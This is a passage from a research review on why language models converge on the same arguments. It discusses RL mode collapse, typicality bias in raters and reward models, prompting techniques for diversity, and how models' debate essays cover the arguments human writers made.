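Suppose the reference model argues that library fines cost too much four times as often as it argues that they are unfair to poor families. There are then three cases to consider:

- If both arguments earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 4 to 1, whatever the value of β. The fairness argument survives, but training never makes it more common.
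- If the cost argument earns 0.1 more and β is 0.1, the ratio rises to about 11 to 1.
- If the cost argument earns 0.1 more and β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the ratio grows by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The fairness argument would effectively never appear.

So a slight preference can eliminate an alternative that is nearly as good. But the formula doesn't explain why the preferred arguments are the common ones. If the fairness argument's reward were 0.1 higher than the cost argument's and β were 0.001, the same calculation would eliminate the cost argument.

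The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. In a small experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the standard method, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. This was usually, but not always, 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula predicts that the ratio between the two should not change, so a collapse onto the less likely number must have come from the training process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

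GX-Chen and colleagues found a much milder effect in a more realistic experiment. They trained a small chat model on real user requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to each test question. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the training method, and these differences are well within the margin of error. An embedding-based measure of variety fell by about 12%. When they changed the rewards to favour good but unlikely answers, the count rose to between 4.14 and 4.62, again with wide margins of error. Mathematically, reinforcement learning can remove nearly all variety, but a single ordinary training run may remove little.

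### Why common answers earn higher rewards

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why the common answer tends to win. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If the people who compare answers for preference training do the same, typical answers will get higher scores than equally useful but less typical ones. The researchers call this typicality bias and write the reward as:

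R(y) = U(y) + α × log π(y) + noise

Here U(y) is how useful the answer y really is, π(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The probability measures typicality because a base model learns what text usually looks like. If α is above zero, a more typical answer gets a higher reward than an equally useful but less typical one.

With the base model as the reference model, the KL formula then gives equally useful answers probabilities proportional to π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, γ is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. If α is five times β and three equally useful answers start at 60%, 30% and 10%, the first ends at over 98%.

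The formula applies to whole texts, so arguments with a stock phrasing would gain at the expense of equally popular arguments that people make in their own words. Suppose two arguments each make up half of the base model's output, but people always word the first the same way and word the second in fifty equally likely ways. The first argument is then one text with a probability of 50%, and the second is fifty texts at 1% each. With γ at 2, the first argument ends up with about 98% of the total.

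Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

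This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much variety the bias removes. Correctness is only one part of quality. If clearly organised answers are both more predictable and more helpful, some of the estimated bias reflects reasonable judgement. The estimates are also based on typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they can't simply be put into the formula to predict how narrow a real model will become.

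Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity after successive stages of training. They used Tulu 3, an open family of models with a published version for each stage, and had each version continue poems. Average embedding distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example responses, and 10.8% after training on preferences.

About 70% of the drop therefore came before preference training began, so a bias in preference comparisons can't explain that part. The example responses may have narrowed the output by teaching the model one standard way to answer. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can leave a model's answers either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Preference training then roughly halved the remaining diversity, which fits the typicality account. These drops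 were measured on poems, though, and embedding distance also reflects style and subject.

### Do automatic evaluators favour common arguments?

Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test on arguments, using six automatic evaluators. Developers often use such evaluators to score answers, both to train models and to compare them. Three of the six were reward models, two that predict general human preferences and one for creative writing. In the other three, a language model followed instructions for judging. The MT-Bench instructions cover qualities such as helpfulness and depth, WildBench uses a checklist for each question, and the third evaluator scores 15 aspects of argument quality.

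They first compared essays whose main argument was shared with at least one other essay against essays whose main argument was unique. They did this in 102 debates, separately for human essays and for essays that models wrote under a diversity instruction. They then compared human and plain-prompt model essays with equivalent main arguments, using 550 pairs from 140 debates. The table shows the percentage of debates in which each evaluator favoured the shared argument (first comparison) or the model's essay (second comparison). An evaluator with no preference would be at about 50%.

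| Evaluator | Shared argument favoured (human essays) | Shared argument favoured (model essays) | Model essay favoured over human essay with the same argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (general preferences) | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| WildBench | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| ArmoRM (general preferences) | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100.0% |
| MT-Bench | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
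| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

All six evaluators favoured shared arguments in both groups of essays, although the creative-writing model's 59.3% was not statistically significant. The result for human essays matters most, because a preference for the style of model prose can't explain it. The two general reward models also favoured shared arguments when given a short summary of the argument instead of the full essay.

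These figures count debates and don't measure how strongly an evaluator preferred one essay to another. Shared arguments may also be better on average, since several writers might independently choose an argument because it is strong. The evaluator for argument quality favoured them too, which fits that explanation. But the four general-purpose evaluators mostly favoured them in more debates than the two focused on argument or writing quality did, so quality may not be the whole reason. Whatever the cause, training a model on rewards from such an evaluator would make rare arguments even rarer.

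The last column shows that five of the six evaluators strongly favoured the model's essay even when a person and a model made the same argument. Training on those scores could be a second source of convergence, because it would reinforce how models already write as well as what they argue.

### Why models from different companies agree

Typicality bias could also explain why separately developed models converge. Training that sharpens a distribution pushes each model towards the answer that was already most likely under its base model. If companies train their base models on much of the same web text, those answers will often coincide, so two models that began with broad, similar distributions could both narrow to the same answer.

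Two results give this some indirect support. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models from two companies, and human ratings favoured typical answers by about the same amount with both. The six evaluators, which come from several research groups, also favour typical answers. But neither result shows that the five models in Kim and colleagues' study had similar base models or similar rewards, and the models' developers don't publish enough detail to check.

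A model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to produce others. When asked to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a set of answers with probabilities, the distribution of states in Claude 4 Sonnet's answers was close to their distribution in a large collection of web text. Much of the variety from pre-training therefore seems to survive, at least for simple facts, though a plain prompt rarely brings it out.

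### Is some of the lost variety only apparent?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training reduces useful variety less than it seems to. They attribute most of the apparent loss to two changes. Post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, which had made the base model's output look diverse. It also makes answers longer, so that one answer combines points the base model would have spread over several. For example, a base model might give the cost argument in one run and the fairness argument in another, while the post-trained model gives both every time. The post-trained model's answers are then more alike, but a reader learns no less from them.

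Sorensen and colleagues had similarly suggested that preference training might push models towards Overton pluralism if users prefer answers that present several views.

This reading fits several of the findings well. Some of the drop in the diversity of Tulu's poems may be the loss of incoherent or off-topic text, because embedding distance counts a bad continuation as a different one. The reading also helps explain why all five models gave both a benefit and a danger in the Silicon Valley debate, and why models take weaker stances, since an essay that combines two views tends to have a hedged main argument.

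This explanation accounts less well for the comparison with human writers. Editors had commissioned and published the arguments that models left out, so these were not poor answers that any sensible filter would remove. The models also did not make up for having fewer main arguments by giving more reasons in each essay. In the 16 Times debates where Kim and colleagues compared essays with the same main argument, plain-prompt essays averaged 4.38 sub-arguments and human essays averaged 4.56. However, the word limit left little room for more, so a longer chat answer might include more views.

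Longer answers don't seem to solve the problem either. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, answers could present several views, but every model covered less than half of the viewpoints on average, and each left out some that other models represented.

Quality control also doesn't easily explain the effect of a user revealing a belief, since an argument for library fines doesn't become worse when the user dislikes fines. Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain the effect either. A separate tendency to reward agreement seems a more likely cause.

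Researchers could separate real losses of variety from apparent ones by giving the same debates to a base model and its post-trained version, discarding the base model's unusable answers, and counting the distinct arguments that remain. Kim and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and Zhang and colleagues compared training stages using poems, so neither study shows how much of the convergence on contested questions comes from post-training.

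## Which kinds of instruction make the answers more varied?

Studies seem to disagree about how much it helps to ask a model for variety. In some, adding a sentence that asks for diverse perspectives changes almost nothing, while in others, asking for many different answers produces far more distinct ones than a plain prompt. Much of this conflict probably comes from whether the researchers collected the answers through separate requests or a single one. When a model writes twenty answers in reply to one request, it can avoid repeating itself because the earlier answers are in the text it is continuing. Separate requests share no text, so the model has no earlier answers to work from.

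### Asking for the values behind an opinion

*How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to get diverse opinions from a model. The prompt gave a statement, such as "It's okay to have privacy", and asked for as many opinions as possible from different people, all in one reply. Each opinion needed a stance, a reason and one or more criteria, which are words for the values behind the opinion, such as autonomy or trust. The researchers expected that naming the values would lead to more varied reasons, because people often argue from their values.

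They compared this with a prompt that asked for stances and reasons but not criteria. Both prompts normally included a worked example with ten opinions on another statement, five on each side. The test statements were 500 social norms and 67 claims from Change My View, a Reddit debate forum. The table shows the average embedding distance between a model's reasons, without and with criteria.

| Model | Social norms | Change My View |
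|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.388 → 0.392 | 0.370 → 0.378 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 → 0.355 | 0.348 → 0.376 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.315 → 0.320 | 0.316 → 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 → 0.310 | 0.237 → 0.283 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 → 0.319 | 0.135 → 0.191 |
| GPT-3 | 0.195 → 0.267 | 0.153 → 0.205 |
| GPT-4 without the worked example | 0.318 → 0.289 | 0.267 → 0.241 |

Asking for criteria increased variety most in the weaker models. The distance rose by about a third for GPT-3 but by only 1% to 2% for GPT-4. Without the worked example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied, perhaps because the prompt didn't show what a criterion should look like.

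For GPT-4, the worked example mattered more than the criteria. With the simpler prompt, adding the example raised the distance from 0.318 to 0.388 on social norms and from 0.267 to 0.370 on Change My View. GPT-4 also wrote an average of 9.9 opinions with an example, compared with 6.8 without one. Five examples produced less variety than one, and the researchers suggest that models then stick too closely to the examples' content.

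These distances don't always correspond to variety that people notice. Crowdworkers compared lists that GPT-3.5 had written with and without criteria, and chose the one with more diverse opinions. On social norms, they chose the lists with criteria for 58% of statements when the opinions agreed with the statement and 60% when the opinions disagreed. On Change My View, the figures were 37% and 53%, even though criteria had raised GPT-3.5's embedding distance there by 19%. This comparison used only 30 claims, so it doesn't show that criteria made the lists worse, but it gives little support to the measured gain.

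### When do new opinions stop coming?

Hayati and colleagues also used a method they called step-by-step recall. GPT-4 first wrote one opinion on a statement, and the next prompt included that opinion as an example. The researchers asked for 2 opinions on the same statement, then 5, and so on up to 20. To measure variety, they had GPT-4 group criteria with similar meanings and counted the groups.

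At 20 opinions, the median social norm had eight groups of criteria on the agreeing side and seven on the disagreeing side. Change My View claims had a median of seven on each side. The medians were only four and five for arguing that a text was or was not hate speech. For continuing a story, which has no sides, the median was 20.

The researchers describe this as a search for a saturation point, beyond which the model produces no new perspectives. The hate speech results fit that description fairly well. For social norms and Change My View, however, the number of groups was still rising when the experiment stopped, so the limit of 20 opinions may have held the count down. A later paper, *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, does report that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to repeat answers long before people on an extended search have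 seen enough to choose.

### Was GPT-4 "on par with human"?

According to the paper's abstract, the model's ability to produce diverse opinions is "on par with human". To test this, Hayati and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write at least three reasons for each side of 100 social norms and the 67 Change My View claims. GPT-4 extracted the criteria from these reasons and grouped them as before. The table gives the average number of groups per statement.

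| Statements and side | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Change My View, agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Change My View, disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

People had more groups than GPT-4 in all four rows, and on Change My View GPT-4 had about a quarter fewer. But three workers wrote about each statement, so the table compares one model with several people. A single worker usually had fewer groups than GPT-4, while two or more usually matched or exceeded it. "On par with human" therefore overstates GPT-4's results in the table but understates how it compares with one worker. GPT-4 offered about as many kinds of consideration as two crowdworkers who each had to supply three reasons per side and earned $2 for every five statements.

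GPT-4 could produce as many groups as people and still give different reasons. Its frequent criteria matched people's 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones, by the researchers' measure of overlap. These figures could overstate the overlap because GPT-4 also chose the words that described the human opinions.

The human answers have problems too. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that parents are nearly always to blame when a child struggles at school, but the three human reasons listed under "agree" all argue against blaming parents. If many answers were like this, the number of criteria groups would be a poor measure of how many good arguments people had found for each side.

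### Four cheap measures

Yao tested four simple ways to increase variety. Each model answered each of the 100 open-ended questions 20 times, this time in separate calls. Another model extracted the opinions from these answers, and Yao computed the average embedding distance between them. With a plain prompt, this distance was between 0.54 and 0.63, depending on the model. The table shows how much each method changed the distance. Yao tested temperature on five models and the other three methods on six.

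| Measure | What Yao changed | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for diversity | Added "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding." | +0.007 | +0.001 to +0.015 |
| Higher temperature | Raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 | +0.002 | +0.001 to +0.004 |
| Demographic keywords | Added that respondents vary in age, gender, race, occupation, education, income and politics | +0.002 | −0.003 to +0.011 |
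| Personality traits | Gave each call one of five descriptions, such as analytical and cautious | +0.025 | +0.007 to +0.040 |

The first three had negligible effects. But when asked for diversity, five of the six models expressed more opinions per question, and Qwen's average rose from 364 to 427. The opinions were hardly any further apart, however. For Kimi and Qwen, the distance increased on roughly 70% of questions, so the effect is probably real but too small to matter much in practice.

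*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* had reached a similar conclusion in experiments on book reviews and computer code, where changing the sampling settings or the prompt was not enough to restore variety.

Personality traits worked better, probably because they make the calls differ from one another. With the other three measures, all 20 calls for a question receive the same prompt, so a reminder that respondents vary in age and income does not instruct any particular call to answer as someone young or poor. Traits still achieved only about 37% of the gain from a one-sentence persona prompt naming an occupation.

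### One call or many?

A general instruction, such as a request for diverse perspectives, changes the probabilities of the possible answers in the same way for every separate call. Suppose that, after such a request, a model argues in 80% of calls that library fines cost too much to collect, in 15% that they are unfair to poor families, and in 5% that they waste librarians' time. Five separate calls would produce about 1.8 different arguments on average. If the model instead wrote three arguments in one reply without repeating itself, it would include them all.

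This would explain why Yao's request for diversity did so little while other studies report large gains from asking for a set of answers. But this explanation is an inference from studies that used different models, questions and measures, and none of them varied only whether the earlier answers were available. Several experiments come close to testing it.

The closest evidence on opinions comes from another part of Yao's study. Models without a persona answered a question and then twice received the neutral follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?", with the whole conversation still in the prompt. Across six models, the average distance between opinions was 0.044 to 0.062 higher than with separate calls, about seven times the average gain from the request for diversity.

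The number of opinions can't explain this result, because all six models expressed fewer opinions in the conversations than in the separate answers, yet those opinions formed more groups of similar content. DeepSeek, for example, expressed 317 opinions in 15 answers spread over five conversations, and these formed 218 groups. Its 20 separate answers contained 328 opinions, which formed 114 groups. Most of the increase in distance came with the first follow-up, and the second added only 0.009 to 0.016.

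The follow-up kept the earlier answers in the prompt and also asked for something further, so either or both changes could explain the increase. Some of it may also come from models drifting into side issues. A model that has already given its best arguments about fines might move on to library funding in general, and embedding distance would count that as variety.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, using general requests such as suggesting a title for a memoir. They asked models for one answer per call, for two different answers per call, or for a list of every answer they could think of. They repeated each request until they had 50 answers, then used a trained classifier to count how many differed in meaning. For a model picked at random from 18 open models, the averages were:

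- 13.7 different answers with one per call
- 18.3 with two per call
- 27.8 with the list

Even with the list prompt, nearly half of the 50 answers were repeats. Each model typically wrote between 4 and 14 answers per list, so it took several calls to reach 50, and a model writing one list had no way to avoid answers already in another. Newer commercial models did no better by this count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 different answers, GPT-5.4 gave 27.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 23.7.

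The lists were more varied but scored lower for quality, averaging 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.9 for one answer per call. On a second set of requests, the answers in lists were also about two thirds shorter. Someone looking for objections may not mind short answers, since they can ask the model to develop the promising ones. A reward model gave the quality scores, and Kim and colleagues found that evaluators of this kind favour arguments that several writers share, so some of the apparent loss of quality could reflect a bias against unusual answers.

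A third comparison comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*. They asked four models to name ten people in a given profession and used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the names were spread over nationalities, ethnicities and regions. Normalised entropy is 0 if every name falls into one category and 1 if the names are spread as evenly as possible. The plain prompt scored between 0.311 and 0.325.

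In this experiment, adding "Please try to be as diverse as possible" changed the score by −0.003 to +0.055 and noticeably helped three of the four models. Each reply contained ten names, so the model could vary them within a single call. Step-by-step recall, which put the model's earlier answers into the next prompt, raised the score by 0.048 to 0.063 and did better than the simple request on all four models.

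In one of Yao's experiments, explicitly asking for new opinions did not make the answers more varied, even though the simulated participants could read each other's earlier answers. Five participants discussed each question over three rounds. In one version, the prompt for the later rounds asked each participant for a position, reason or trade-off that nobody had yet expressed. The average distance between opinions was 0.680, compared with 0.723 when the prompt only asked participants to continue the discussion. At equal sample sizes, both versions had about 57 groups of opinions.

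Participants could read the earlier contributions in both versions, so this result concerns the instruction and doesn't show that seeing earlier answers is useless. Yao suggests that participants met the request by adding conditions and caveats to points already made. For example, a participant might answer the argument that fines are unfair to poor families by proposing an exemption for children, which is new but close to what came before. Yao ran this test on only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

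On balance, the evidence supports asking for a set of answers in one call over repeating a general request in separate calls. Kim and colleagues took the first approach with their diversity instruction, asking for a whole set of essays in one response.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, also asks for several answers in one call, but the model must give a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then picks one of the five at random, weighted by those probabilities.

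For library fines, a model might list the cost argument at 50%, the fairness argument at 30% and three others at lower percentages. A program that picks arguments at these rates would choose the fairness argument in about three runs out of ten, even if a plain prompt almost never produced it. The model writes these percentages as part of its answer, and they can differ greatly from how often it would actually produce each argument.

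In Zhang and colleagues' test with US states, asking for a list of answers with probabilities brought out answers that a plain prompt rarely gives, but states are much easier to list than arguments. A user who wants coverage can also keep the whole list instead of drawing from it at random, and then the probabilities add little. Liu and colleagues found that asking for probabilities with their general requests worked no better than asking for all possible answers.

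None of these tests used contested questions. Yao mentions verbalized sampling as something that future versions of the opinion experiment could include.

### Prompts in several languages

Separate calls can also produce different answers if each uses a different prompt. In multilingual prompting, Wang and colleagues translated a question into several languages, ran each version separately, translated the replies back into English and combined them. Their main experiments used English, Chinese and Japanese.

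Each prompt also contained a cultural cue. The basic version told the model it was, for example, a Chinese-speaking assistant. The enhanced version gave it a name, a birthplace and a favourite food. These cues were necessary because translation alone did not increase variety in preliminary experiments.

The researchers tested this method on opinions, but only in multiple-choice form. They selected social norms that 25% to 75% of human annotators agreed with. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote two answers that agreed and two that disagreed, each with a different reason. The models then chose one answer in each language. The table shows the normalised entropy of the reasons GPT-4o chose and of its agreement or disagreement.

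| Three prompts to GPT-4o | Reasons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| English, reworded, at temperature 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.128 |
| English, with random personas | 0.166 | 0.150 |
| English, with enhanced cultural cues | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| Three languages, with basic cues | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| Three languages, with enhanced cues | 0.300 | 0.247 |

The gain over rewording was large, but for GPT-4o most of it came from the cultural cues. Translating the enhanced prompts added only 0.020 to its score for reasons and 0.002 to its score for agreement. Translation mattered more for GPT-4o-mini, whose score for reasons rose from 0.167 with enhanced cues in English to 0.304 with the same cues in three languages.

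With three answers and two sides, the answers are either unanimous or split two to one. GPT-4o's agreement score of 0.247 with the best method therefore means that its three answers split on about a quarter of the statements, compared with about 8% when the researchers only reworded the prompt. Three randomly chosen annotators would split far more often, on 56% to 75% of these statements, depending on how evenly they divide overall.

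Llama 8B came closer to the human level, with an agreement score of about 0.47 in three languages. Some of the variation in its answers may be error, since a small model could answer differently in Japanese because it misread the statement.

The multiple-choice format also limits what these results show about arguments. The models could only pick from four reasons that GPT-4o had already written, so the experiment measures how widely their choices spread. It can't show whether a prompt in another language produces new reasons, which matters more to someone collecting objections to a policy.

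When Wang and colleagues raised the number of languages from three to five for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, variety generally increased further. The language of the prompt also affected accuracy. When the task was to name people, human checkers could confirm 92 of 105 Chinese names if the basic prompt was in Chinese, but only 77 of 105 if it was in English and described the assistant as Chinese-speaking. Invented names create false diversity, and cultural cues might similarly lead a model to invent opinions for a group.

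### Dividing up the possible answers

*SimpleStrat* addresses the problem that a model may strongly favour one answer even when several are equally good. In its opening example, a model playing rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. The method has the model divide the possible answers into categories, called strata, and then samples from different strata. The choice of stratum does not depend on which answer the model favours, so separate calls can produce different kinds of answer.

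The researchers tested the method on CoverageQA, a set of questions with many equally plausible answers. With GPT-4o, the method produced up to four times as many of the valid answers as the comparison method did. With Llama 3, the answers were more evenly spread, with their KL divergence from a uniform distribution falling by 0.36 on average. In creative writing, the method at temperature 0 gave more varied results than raising the temperature to 1 did.

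The procedure would be easy to adapt to opinions, which these tests did not cover. For library fines, a model could divide the arguments into those about money, fairness, reading habits and the work of librarians. A program would then pick one category for each call and ask for an argument of that kind. Unlike a general request for diverse perspectives, this would give the calls different tasks.

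Contested questions would still be harder than CoverageQA because they have no complete list of valid answers to check against. The model also generates the strata, so it can leave some out. For example, someone might object to library fines on privacy grounds because overdue notices reveal what they have borrowed. If the model doesn't list privacy as a category, sampling more from the other categories won't reliably produce that argument.

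## Which human arguments does a diversity instruction recover, and which does it miss?

Asking a model for variety can make its answers differ from one another without bringing them closer to the arguments people make. Kim and colleagues tested for both effects by giving their five models a diversity instruction and comparing the results with the human essays on the same debates.

For each debate, each model wrote all its essays in one reply, with one essay per human writer. The prompt included instructions to vary the claims, reasons and structure, and to think of the range of responses a group of human writers would produce, along with a note that real commentators can disagree sharply. Each essay had to be 250 to 450 words.

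This instruction is stronger than a general request to consider diverse perspectives, because it specifies what should vary and describes the target. The model could also see the essays it had already written. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a user could get from a single careful prompt. The researchers asked for plain text with a marker line before each essay, because in pilot runs several models dropped essays or cut them short when they had to return more than three in a structured data format.

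### Variety and coverage are different quantities

The table shows how often the main argument of a model's essay appeared in none of its other essays on the same Times debate, and what share of the distinct human main arguments the model covered. Kim and colleagues give figures for the models with the lowest and highest coverage, and the other three fall between them.

| Writer | Unique main arguments | Coverage of human main arguments |
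|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 50–55% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.2% | 50–55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 50% (lowest) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.6% | 50–55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 55% (highest) |
| People | 61.9% | – |

The human baseline here is 61.9% rather than 65.3% because it counts every essay in a debate, as the models' figures do. Against that baseline, DeepSeek and Claude were about as varied as the human writers, GPT and MiniMax were less varied, and Gemini was far more so.

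The 3.4% for plain prompts is not a baseline for these rates, because it compares different models with one another.

Gemini's unique rate was 24 percentage points higher than Claude's, but its coverage was only 5 points higher. GPT had the lowest unique rate but covered at least as many human arguments as Claude. To see how this can happen, suppose five people write about library fines and make four distinct arguments: that fines cost too much to collect (two writers), that they are unfair to poor families, that they waste librarians' time, and that overdue notices invade privacy. One model writes two essays on cost, two on fairness and one on librarians' time. Only one of its five arguments is unique, a rate of 20%, but it covers three of the four human arguments. A second model writes one essay on cost and four on different points that no person made. Its unique rate is 100%, but its coverage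 is 25%.

The unique rate also exaggerates differences in how many arguments a set contains. If two of five essays match, the unique rate drops from 100% to 60%, but the number of distinct arguments only drops from five to four. Gemini's lead over Claude therefore amounts to only about half an extra argument for every five essays. For all five models, many of the arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments, so an extra argument often added nothing to coverage.

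The diversity instruction still helped. People made roughly four distinct main arguments in a typical Times debate, so one plain-prompt essay, with its single main argument, covers about a quarter of them at best. A set of essays written under the instruction covers about half. The model wrote at least as many essays as there were distinct human arguments, so there were enough essays to cover them all. But full coverage is not a realistic target, since another group of human writers would also miss some of the first group's arguments.

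### Arguments that several people make are easier to recover

Kim and colleagues also pooled the essays from all five models and counted a human argument as recovered if any of the models made it. Coverage was 73.9% in the Times debates. It was lower in the longer Boston Review forums, at 63.1%, possibly because more of the human arguments there were unique.

The pooled essays covered 73.9% of the human arguments, which is not much of a gain given that there were five times as many essays as human writers. The models tended to recover the same arguments and miss the same ones. If each model had independently covered a random half of the human arguments, the five together would have covered about 97%. On average, 2.45 of the five models recovered a given human argument, or about 3.3 counting only the arguments that at least one model recovered.

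Pooled together, the five models recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several writers in a debate had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. The overall rate was 73.9%. These rates imply that about four in five distinct human arguments came from a single writer, and that such arguments made up nearly everything the models missed.

Some of this difference comes from the scoring method. A model gets credit for a shared argument if it matches any one writer's version, so an argument made by three writers has three chances of a match. If each version had an independent 67.8% chance of being matched, the models would recover about 90% of arguments made by two writers and 97% of those made by three. Versions of the same argument are not independent, so the real effect must be smaller, but the 30-point gap still overstates how strongly the models favour popular arguments.

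The type of question mattered less. Pooled coverage was 79.0% for yes-or-no questions and 69.7% for open-ended ones, which allow more kinds of answer.

### What the missed arguments look like

When Kim and colleagues read through the results, they found that models most reliably recovered broad, direct answers to the question. Missed arguments more often involved specific examples, narrower proposals or a framing particular to the author. They give several examples that none of the five models produced, even with the diversity instruction:

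- On whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, one of four writers wanted higher entrance fees, to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance.
- On whether veganism is good for everyone, one of six argued for eating less meat because industrial animal products are getting worse and less safe.
- On whether to reduce corporate funding of research, two of four argued that it can't replace public money for basic, high-risk work.
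- On the appeal of astrology, two of five pointed to the brain's tendency to look for patterns, even where none are valid.

These arguments are not obscure. Charging more for a crowded park is a standard economist's answer, and pattern-seeking is a common explanation of why people believe in astrology. The last two arguments were also made by two writers each, so they are rare exceptions to the rule that models recover arguments shared by more than one writer. Models do recover some specific arguments. On whether restaurants should put salt shakers on tables, two of six writers argued that seasoning should be left to the chef, and so did all five models.

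A few of the omissions may depend on how strictly the judge model defined a match. In a debate about rebuilding coastal property with federal money, all five models argued for moving funds from reconstruction in risky areas to relocation and prevention. The judge credited none of them with one writer's argument that the government should cut subsidies and change land-use policy to limit development in those areas. Many readers would consider these versions of the same position.

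The omissions are clearer in the debate on Silicon Valley's influence in Washington. Every model still gave the argument that all five had given with a plain prompt. Two of the five added one human writer's point that relying on private contractors leaves the government less able to regulate the industry. None of the five made the human arguments about demographic diversity, work visas or how ordinary the industry's lobbying is.

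### The debate on cleanliness, argument by argument

Nine people wrote essays on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, so each model also wrote nine under the diversity instruction. The table lists the main arguments that Kim and colleagues selected to illustrate the pattern. The last column gives the number of models that made each argument in at least one of their nine essays.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, plain prompt (of 5) | Models, diversity instruction (of 5) |
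|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The country should teach and enforce hygiene better, especially handwashing, to save lives. | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began with social changes in the 19th century, and advertising that exploits anxiety sustains it. | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, which often leads to misunderstandings. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
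| Rigid control in suburban life is futile, because peace comes from accepting that life is messy. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and more than a matter of wellness or neurosis. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The obsession isolates people and gets in the way of authentic human connection. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are not too obsessed but dangerously inconsistent, with worse hygiene in public than in private. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

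All five models still included the compromise in the first row when instructed to give diverse arguments, so the instruction added to the default answer without replacing it.

The instruction helped most with the arguments in the next two rows, the public health case for more hygiene and a historical explanation. No model's representative answer to the plain prompt made either argument, but four of the five models made each one when told to vary their claims. A general article about American cleanliness would probably contain both.

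Only one model made each of the next three arguments. The passages about suburban life and religious ritual fit the idea that models miss framings particular to an author, since both are unusual angles on cleanliness. The cultural argument, that hygiene standards differ between societies, fits less well because it is broad and familiar. Yet four models wrote nine essays each without making it their main argument. Some may have mentioned it as a supporting reason, which this count excludes.

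On average, a model made 3.2 of the six human arguments in the table, or 53%, which is close to the typical coverage across all the debates. All six count as recovered when the five models are pooled. A researcher who used just one model would most likely have missed the argument about religious ritual, but would have found it by running all five.

### Balanced sides, but weaker stances

In the yes-or-no debates, models given the diversity instruction supported the proposition in 49.6% of essays, compared with 56.1% under the plain prompt and 49.7% for people. Balancing the two sides is the easiest part of the task, because a model that writes several essays in one reply can alternate between for and against. As with the plain prompt, the pooled totals don't show whether the models matched the human balance within each debate.

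The diversity instruction had much less effect on how firmly the essays took a side. With it, 66.4% of model essays were strongly for or against the proposition, compared with 63.4% under the plain prompt and 76.1% of human essays. The instruction closed about a quarter of the gap between model and human essays, but even that is uncertain because the labelling model often disagreed with a human annotator about the strength of a stance.

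The prompt called for varied stances but not for firmly one-sided essays. It also called for essays grounded in evidence and reasoning, which may have encouraged the models to qualify their positions. Users who want essays that reject a proposal outright may need to request them explicitly.

A similar weakness appears in model feedback on proposed US regulations. Spangher and colleagues used their collection of public comments to build DOCKETBench, which tests how closely a model's feedback on a proposed rule resembles the comments the rule received. Among human claims, 30.4% opposed the proposal, compared with 5.1% of claims by GPT-5 mini. The model recommended changes to the proposal in 85.9% of its claims. An agency that relied on such feedback could underestimate opposition to the rule.

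### Would other debates or newer models give a different result?

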